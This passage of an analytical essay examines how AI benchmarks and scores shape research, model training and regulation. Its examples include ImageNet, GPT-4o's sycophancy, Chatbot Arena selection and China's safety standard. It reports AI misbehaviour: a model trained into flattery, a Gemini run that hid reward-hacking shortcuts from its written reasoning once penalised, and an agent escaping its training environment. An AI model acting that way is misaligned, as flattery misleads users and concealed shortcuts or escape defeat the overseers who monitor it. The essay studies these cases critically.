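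Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet changed how researchers judged success as well as which method won. Older methods, such as support vector machines, often do better than neural networks when data are scarce. A competition with a million images and no limit on computing favours neural networks, and its scores don't account for the cost of data and electricity. People who cared more about privacy, energy use or whether a small laboratory could take part might have preferred a different competition.

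The dates, scores and dataset sizes are well documented, but it is less certain that size explains ImageNet's influence. AlexNet also won by a remarkable margin, and a fifth victory may have persuaded people who had dismissed the first four. In 2019, Dotan and Milli pointed out that deep learning did worse at logical reasoning, so success with photographs did not guarantee success elsewhere. That objection is much weaker now that deep learning systems prove major theorems. People who expected in 2012 that the method would generalise were right, although the competition gave them only weak evidence.

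### How few datasets researchers use

If benchmarks create path dependence, researchers should cluster around old datasets even when newer ones suit their work better. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, tested this with records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets. They studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If researchers use dataset *i* a total of *x*ᵢ times, and there are *n* datasets with an average of x̄ uses, then

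G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²x̄).

The researchers multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one.

By 2020 the median task had a concentration score of 0.60. For a task with five datasets and 100 uses, that could mean one dataset was used 68 times and the other four 8 times each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the researchers estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language processing.

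In most research communities, most papers used datasets borrowed from another task, even though the majority of the datasets in use were made for the task at hand. Only 7.5 per cent of papers on generating images tested their models on a dataset built for that purpose. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses.

Koch and colleagues also give innocent explanations. A benchmark needs many users before researchers can tell whether it is good, and only a few institutions can afford to build a large dataset or have access to medical records. They also say they can't tell from their data whether those institutions shape the field's research agenda.

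Those figures are dated, and later measurements are patchier. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covers, more than half of the papers that use a public dataset use at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset from 2013. For recommender systems, which suggest films or products, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that papers use an average of 2.9 datasets, and that a few benchmarks dominate while many others are rarely used. ImageNet also remains in circulation through copies and variants. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) counts 876 datasets with "imagenet" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These figures show that concentration persists, but not whether it has risen or fallen since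 2020.

### From a few datasets to one kind of method

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking narrowed the range of methods researchers use as well as the range of datasets. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the officials who introduced benchmarking at DARPA. They also searched archives and used 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 to estimate how often researchers published on five approaches to AI.

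Koch and Peterson write that researchers in most sciences judge a contribution slowly and by many standards, including accuracy, simplicity and how well it explains things. Benchmarking replaced these with predictive accuracy, which anyone could read off a table. Deep learning could keep raising accuracy with more data and computing, so it benefited most when technology companies began to supply both. Eriksson and colleagues' summary of the results says that several rival approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson argue that once only record scores earned prestigious publications, improving a proven method became safer than inventing a new one.

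The publication counts show when the rivals declined, but the explanation for the decline rests on the interviews and the researchers' reading of history. A simpler possible explanation is that support vector machines were worse at the tasks people cared about, in which case they would have faded under any honest form of evaluation.

The shift has since reached other sciences. According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), deep learning has grown faster since 2015 than total scientific output in all four broad domains studied, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lost ground. Regression helps researchers estimate how one factor relates to another, whereas they use deep learning mainly to predict. The trend fits Koch and Peterson's warning that the monoculture would spread, but it could also mean that scientists in other fields found deep learning useful.

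### What shared benchmarks made possible

The same history offers defenders of benchmarking their best evidence. Before benchmarks, AI researchers split into camps around a few famous professors and tested their ideas on toy puzzles. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the projects they funded. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers judged them by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Koch and Peterson themselves think AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up the freedom to judge their own work, and largely for that reason.

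A shared test also stops researchers from choosing the conditions under which their own method wins. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed an existing comparison of methods using different datasets, performance measures, ways of handling missing results and ways of combining scores. Depending on these choices, almost any method could reach almost any rank. Critics of the benchmark lottery have to account for this, because without agreed tests each team can choose an evaluation that favours its own method.

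*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking, though it says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians had reason to expect public benchmarks to fail, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model to the same test may end up fitting its quirks. Testers are supposed to keep test data secret for this reason, but machine learning researchers put it online and competed on it for years. When other researchers built new test sets for popular image benchmarks, they found less of this overfitting than theory had led them to fear.

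ImageNet can count as evidence against path dependence. Most computer vision researchers had abandoned convolutional networks before 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to embrace it. A public score let an unfashionable method overturn the experts' consensus. But AlexNet was already far better than its competitors when it entered. A benchmark helps much less when a method, like method B, needs two more years of work before it can take the lead.

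### Why nobody knows how large the effect is

The steering effect is the difference between what researchers did and what they would have done without the benchmark, and only the first can be observed. ImageNet's rise coincided with faster graphics chips, many more online photographs and heavy investment by technology companies, any of which might have made deep learning prominent by itself. Wilson's estimate of "many more years" is therefore an informed guess.

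Concentration on a few datasets rose less in language processing than in other areas of AI, yet deep learning became dominant there too. This suggests that a field's methods can converge without a sharp rise in concentration. But language researchers also shared a benchmark, GLUE, so the comparison is only limited evidence.

A better study would compare tasks that gained a popular benchmark with similar tasks that didn't. Suppose the number of methods in regular use falls from 10 to 4 in tasks with a new benchmark, and from 10 to 7 in tasks without one. The benchmark would then seem to account for three of the six methods lost. But people build benchmarks for tasks that already attract attention, and those tasks might have converged on fewer methods anyway. Benchmarks also influence research on other tasks. ImageNet changed how researchers worked on speech and text, so tasks without their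 own benchmark don't show how research would have developed without ImageNet.

Datasets withdrawn for reasons unrelated to research methods can also help show whether benchmarks steer research. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a popular face recognition dataset, after a controversy over privacy. The withdrawal had nothing to do with which methods did well on the dataset, so if researchers then began to try a wider range of methods, that would be evidence that the dataset had narrowed the range they tried before.

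### Whether benchmarking is unjust

Steering may also be unfair, whether or not it slows progress. In August 2026 Branford and Kraft argued that benchmarking harms smaller laboratories and marginalised groups although hardly anyone intends it. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom oppression doesn't require a tyrant. Ordinary rules and habits can also prevent people from developing and using their abilities. Young described five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking:

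- *Exploitation*: researchers everywhere work to raise the same scores, but large companies gain most because they can turn the improvements into products.
- *Marginalisation*: laboratories without expensive computers can't compete, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention.
- *Powerlessness*: skilled researchers take part under rules they can't change, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
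- *Cultural imperialism*: the standards of one group, mostly Western, pass for universal ones.

They call the result an avoidable structural injustice, a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. Nobody designed the system to do harm, but powerful organisations could change it and haven't, much as rich states could end homelessness. The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
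|---|---|
| A few elite institutions make the most popular benchmarks | Data, including the counts by Koch and colleagues |
| Popular benchmarks over-represent men and Western places | Data from Kraft's earlier study of question-answering datasets |
| Developers therefore collect less data about other regions | Reasoning: such data cost money and wouldn't raise the score |
| Researchers who work on neglected languages lose recognition | Observation of the field, without figures |
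| Large companies could change the system | A judgement about their influence |
| The harms amount to oppression | Young's theory |

The middle of the table lacks the evidence of cause and effect that the argument depends on. Researchers could start to fill this gap by checking whether, after HELM Arabic appeared in December 2025, developers collected more Arabic data and specialists in Arabic got more citations.

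Shared benchmarks also help small laboratories in some ways. Rich institutions pay for the data, and anyone with a high score can prove their work is good without a famous name. AlexNet, for example, came from a university team of three. Branford and Kraft would reply that competing now costs far more. They reject the view that progress simply requires this expense, and call it a self-fulfilling prophecy that results from defining progress so narrowly. Their argument is only partly convincing, because larger models can do things that smaller ones can't. But a leaderboard could group entries by computing budget, which would give small laboratories a category they could win.

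Branford and Kraft's use of the word "oppression" is the hardest part of their argument to accept. Young's account of powerlessness contrasts professionals, who have authority and respect, with workers who take orders. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that AI researchers are professionals, so they have to extend the idea to people who are respected but can't set the rules. The poorly paid workers who label benchmark data fit Young's description much better. A reader can agree that the competition is unfair to small laboratories and still reserve the word "oppression" for those workers.

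### Famous problems as a yardstick for AI

Mathematicians are now arguing about how benchmarks steer research. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies are damaging the field by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week before the declaration.

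The declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to show how well people understood the subject, because it almost always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. In benchmarking terms, a solved problem was a valid measure of insight as long as people had to solve it themselves. If companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work, mathematicians may get the answer without the understanding that used to come with it.

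As a test of AI, a famous open problem has advantages that few benchmarks share. Mathematicians posed it for their own reasons, often before any AI company existed. There was no published solution for a model to memorise, decades of failure show that the problem is hard, and others can check the proof. A solution is also valuable in itself, unlike a higher GLUE score. Companies have a further motive to work on these problems, because the AI industry regards theorem proving as a key to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

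Mathematicians also disagree about the declaration's premise. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that the field faces a crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who also didn't sign, loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Calling a solution a mere proxy for understanding is therefore a value judgement too, although the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within about a week.

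Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could study an AI's proof in the same way. Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It requires people who are willing to interpret the proofs, and the declaration warns that without them AI's ideas would never become fully alive.

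Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so one of the main reasons for the work has disappeared. Gowers still finds the question of how people do it interesting and valuable. Language models did better than his approach if the measure is theorems proved, but that measure leaves out progress in explaining human reasoning, which the models were not an attempt to do.

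The declaration's larger prediction, that a large number of answers could destroy a source of new ideas, is still unresolved. Mathematicians could test it by comparing problems that AI solved with similar ones that people solved, and counting how often each solution led to simpler proofs, new courses and further theorems. If the AI solutions did as well, those who value understanding would have less to fear, though Tsimerman would still have lost the chance to be first.

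## How scores steer what companies train and release

Scores affect AI companies' products long before the companies use them for publicity. A developer can train a model directly on a score, use scores to choose between candidate versions, and hold back a model that scores too low. It can also quote the results in advertising. AI companies work on famous mathematical problems partly for the publicity a solution brings.

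Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should accompany it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). A poor result on questions about drug doses could delay one model and change how the company trains the next. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

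Whoever designs a test for harmful replies decides what counts as harm and which replies are acceptable. If a test measures a disputed quality, such as political bias, a company adopts one side's definition as soon as it starts training its model to score better.

### Goodhart's law

A score is a good guide for training only if it still tracks the underlying quality once people try to raise the score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The idea spread, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

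Suppose the doctors who wrote the health service's test used the word "sudden" in most of the emergencies and few of the minor complaints. A developer could raise the symptom bot's score by teaching it more medicine, or by training it on similar messages until it sends anyone who writes "sudden" to hospital. The second method is cheaper but does nothing for a patient whose heart attack comes on slowly. Once developers train on such messages, a high score is no longer good evidence of medical knowledge, because either method could have produced it.

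Strathern's wording is too strong, because some measures remain good measures after they become targets. A developer who wants a computer proof checker to accept more theorems has to produce valid proofs, unless the checker has a bug. Image classifiers also overfitted to public benchmarks less than statisticians had feared. How much damage a target does depends on whether developers can raise the score more easily than they can improve the quality it is meant to measure, and on whether anyone would notice if they did.

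### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had unintentionally trained the model to be sycophantic. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the problem first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

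The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, the developer's system rates them, and highly rated replies become more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, called reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. Like the weights in a benchmark average, the weights on these signals set how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another, but they also shape the model's behaviour directly. Rewards can also teach a model to guess at an answer when it should say it doesn't know.

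The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 8 − 4*w* overall and the flattering one scores 6 + 3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Raising *w* from 0.25 to 0.35 would therefore teach the model to prefer the flattering reply, although nobody at the company had decided that flattery was good.

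OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | Results generally looked good |
| Trial by a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | Nothing about sycophancy, which had no release test |

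OpenAI chose favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions. It later called this "the wrong call". The company already knew sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that could stop a release. Users' approval was measured, so it carried more weight in the decision than a principle the company had published.

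OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version on the Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block future launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgement, and it planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but it could still reward sycophancy, because people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

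The explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish how much each change contributed. Retraining the same model without the thumbs-up signal would show whether that signal was the main cause.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Google has published figures for a similar failure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help developers spot bad behaviour, such as taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

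The penalty had made the written reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing, as Goodhart's law predicts, even though a count of only the shortcuts in that reasoning would have shown a large improvement. The sycophancy episode involved a different failure. The thumbs-up signal still measured users' approval accurately, but the model got worse in ways that approval didn't capture.

### Passing by selection

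A developer can also distort a score without training on the test, by choosing which version of a model to release. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist raised this objection to the safety tests in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company keeps training until a snapshot passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model will pass most of the tests even if the underlying problem remains. Anthropic didn't state how it decided when to stop, so this stopping rule is nostalgebraist's inference.

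Suppose a flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a company tests ten equally flawed snapshots and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. Using tests to guide training is meant to remove the flaw, and may well do so. To check whether it has, the company needs a second set of tests that nobody consults until training is over. Developers who used Perspective both to clean their data and to grade the finished model had no such check.

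Outsiders have studied selection most closely on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

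*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Large companies also got more data from the site. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7 per cent between them.

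Arena data help a company train for the leaderboard. When the researchers added more of these data to a small model's training mix, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but their main findings are about counts that the site could check.

The site replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so nobody can advertise the best private result and release a different model. It also said that any company may submit more versions, and that the contest isn't unfair to others when one company chooses to. It disputed some of the counts for open models and objected that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard.

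Part of this reply is right. Picking the best of many versions is ordinary product development if the versions really differ. The trouble comes from luck in the votes. If the versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of σ_v and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of σ_e, both following a bell curve, then the real part of the winner's apparent lead over the average version is on average

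σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

With both at 10 points, the best of 27 versions would lead the average by about 28 points, and half of that lead would be luck. New votes after release would gradually remove that half, but they would not correct for the unequal access to data or for versions that a company has tuned to please voters at the expense of other qualities.

### Llama 4

Meta went further than private testing in April 2025, when it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had customised for conversation, not the model that people could download. When the site tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

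Meta had mentioned that the version was experimental, but the site's operators said it should have made the customisation clearer and had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They then tightened the policy. In an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

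Voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers, but Meta had built that version for the leaderboard and released a different one for people to download. The case therefore shows that scores influenced Meta's marketing, but it is weaker evidence that they influenced its product.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until that announcement, and readers took the score as a result on an independent test.

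Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch AI also began preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The December result came from a different version of o3, which may have used more computing, and Epoch AI's test used a newer set of problems, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. The deal's secrecy and the access to solutions were the problem, because outsiders could no longer tell how much of the score came from mathematical skill. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that the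 deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since somebody has to pay expert mathematicians, and a sponsor who never sees the questions gains little from paying.

### Whether companies follow customers instead

A sceptic could say that scores matter only for advertising, and that companies decide what to train and release based on revenue. On this view, customers soon notice whether a model does their work, and a high benchmark score won't keep a customer whose code doesn't run. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument, since users' approval outweighed the doubts of OpenAI's own experts. So does an interviewee's comment to Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often chosen for business reasons.

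A company with hundreds of millions of customers learns what they want mostly through measurements. OpenAI could count thumbs-up clicks, record which of two replies people chose, track how often they returned, or ask them months later whether the advice had helped. Each measure would lead to a somewhat different chatbot, so a company that wants to follow its customers still has to decide which reaction counts, much as a benchmark maker does.

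Customers also rely on scores, because few can try dozens of models on their own work. Meta would have wasted its effort on 27 private versions if nobody outside the company cared about the ranking. But it may have cared more about investors, journalists and potential employees than about buyers.

The sceptic's case is strongest for qualities that customers can judge quickly, such as speed or working code, and much weaker for harms that appear late or affect other people. A person who wants help with a pathogen won't complain about getting it, and the people at risk aren't part of the conversation. Companies learn little about such harms from sales, so whether they prevent them depends more on tests, rules and their own standards.

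Changes to a leaderboard's scoring rule could help measure how far customers follow scores, because some models move up or down without having changed themselves. If spending then shifted towards the models that had risen, scores would be affecting revenue. If it didn't, sceptics would have a good argument that scores have little effect on what customers buy.

Companies sometimes accept lower revenue. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause had "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's leaders therefore want companies to agree on limits, which would require a shared measure of capability.

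### A yardstick for slowing AI down

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a measure on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

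log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity on unseen text the pretraining loss, because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

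Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at prediction. Perplexity could then serve as a general measure of intelligence even if nobody knows which abilities to test for. This would avoid having to choose tasks, which is a problem for every broad benchmark. He expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes that companies commit to not crossing agreed limits until people can better understand and monitor AI.

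In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

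OpenAI also published its own figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to develop better monitoring.

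These figures depend on which text is measured. OpenAI measured perplexity on a sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. Code is a reasonable choice for a company worried about AI that improves AI, but a sample of medical records or Hindi novels might show different progress. The sample is also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the sudden acceleration could be an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

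Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

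The evidence for Kaplan's first point is strong. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

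Perplexity also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 84 for both. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the second appears to have gone far past the limit. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same company, which would avoid much of the problem.

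Other ways of gaming a limit would be harder to prevent, because a limit gives a company a reason to make its model look less capable than it is, whereas a leaderboard encourages it to make the model look as capable as possible. For example, the company could leave code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later, when the training no longer counts towards the loss.

Kaplan's third objection matters because reinforcement learning has its own safety problems, as the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. A limit on loss is meant to give companies time to make their models safer, but it would also make reinforcement learning more attractive to them. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that companies could use that time to find better training methods.

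The two sides partly agree, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and a limit could combine loss with tests of the finished model. Companies would then have to agree on those tests and their pass marks, which brings back the choices that perplexity seemed to avoid. Using loss alone would be risky because, as Goodhart observed in 1975, a statistical pattern tends to break down once it is used for control. The link between loss and ability was observed while companies were trying to minimize loss. Under a limit, they would instead try to get as much ability as possible at the permitted loss. Even before anyone had that incentive, o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with hardly any change in loss.

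## How governments write values into tests

An agreed limit on AI would need a pass mark that companies could not set themselves. Governments already set some pass marks, and several of their tests score political content directly. China's national standard for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. A month later, the US budget office told federal agencies how to check that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, has measured how often Chinese models repeat claims made by the Chinese Communist Party.

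| | China's standard | US purchasing rules | EU rules for high-risk systems | CAISI's narrative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers score | Replies free of 31 risks; refusals | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | CCP talking points in replies |
| Who decides what a good answer is | The provider, using an official list of risks | The agency, using the vendor's evidence | Usually the provider | US government testers |
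| Pass mark | 90 per cent, plus limits on refusals | No number | An "appropriate" level | None |
| What can follow from failing | A finding of non-compliance | Loss of the contract | Fines and removal from the market | Bad publicity |

### China's 31 risks

China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), rules from 2023 require any model open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review. The standard quantifies that demand and supports the registration of such services. It is much more specific than China's AI Safety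 Governance Framework 2.0, which covers the risks of AI in general.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
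| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, damage to health | 20 |
| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless replies in medicine or finance | 20 |

Regulators in any country would recognize most of these risks. The political ones are in the first group, which includes harming China's image and undermining national unity alongside terrorism.

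The standard doesn't explicitly weight the risks, but its minimum numbers of questions have a similar effect. They add up to 1,130 questions, and 850 of these, or 75 per cent, concern core socialist values and discrimination. Each provider's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 of the questions at random and check the model's replies by hand, then run a similar check with software. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the replies must contain none of the 31 risks. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern incitement to overthrow the socialist system, a model could fail all of them and lose only about 2.5 percentage points. A model that gives risk-free replies 89 per cent of the time would still pass a check of 1,000 questions about one time in six.

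The standard contains no official answer key. Providers write their own questions and criteria for recognising each risk, so a provider that writes easy questions will get a better score. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. It doesn't require the final test to use different questions, which could lead to the problem Goodhart described.

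Some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write the rules, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. CSET considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Answering questions about politics in China

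The standard also sets rules for training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a provider must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks. If a provider judges that 6 per cent of the articles in a newspaper's archive harm the national image, it must leave out the whole archive, including articles on unrelated subjects such as football. After filtering, a manual check of at least 4,000 items must find at least 96 per cent of the training data acceptable, and a software check must find at least 98 per cent acceptable.

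For the refusal test, the provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors try at least 300 from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

The questions a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to talk about the political system without harming the national image or undermining unity, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the official account.

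The standard sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. It tells providers to take measures that bring replies closer to common scientific knowledge and to "mainstream perception". The two can conflict when most people are wrong about a fact.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. White House budget director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order.

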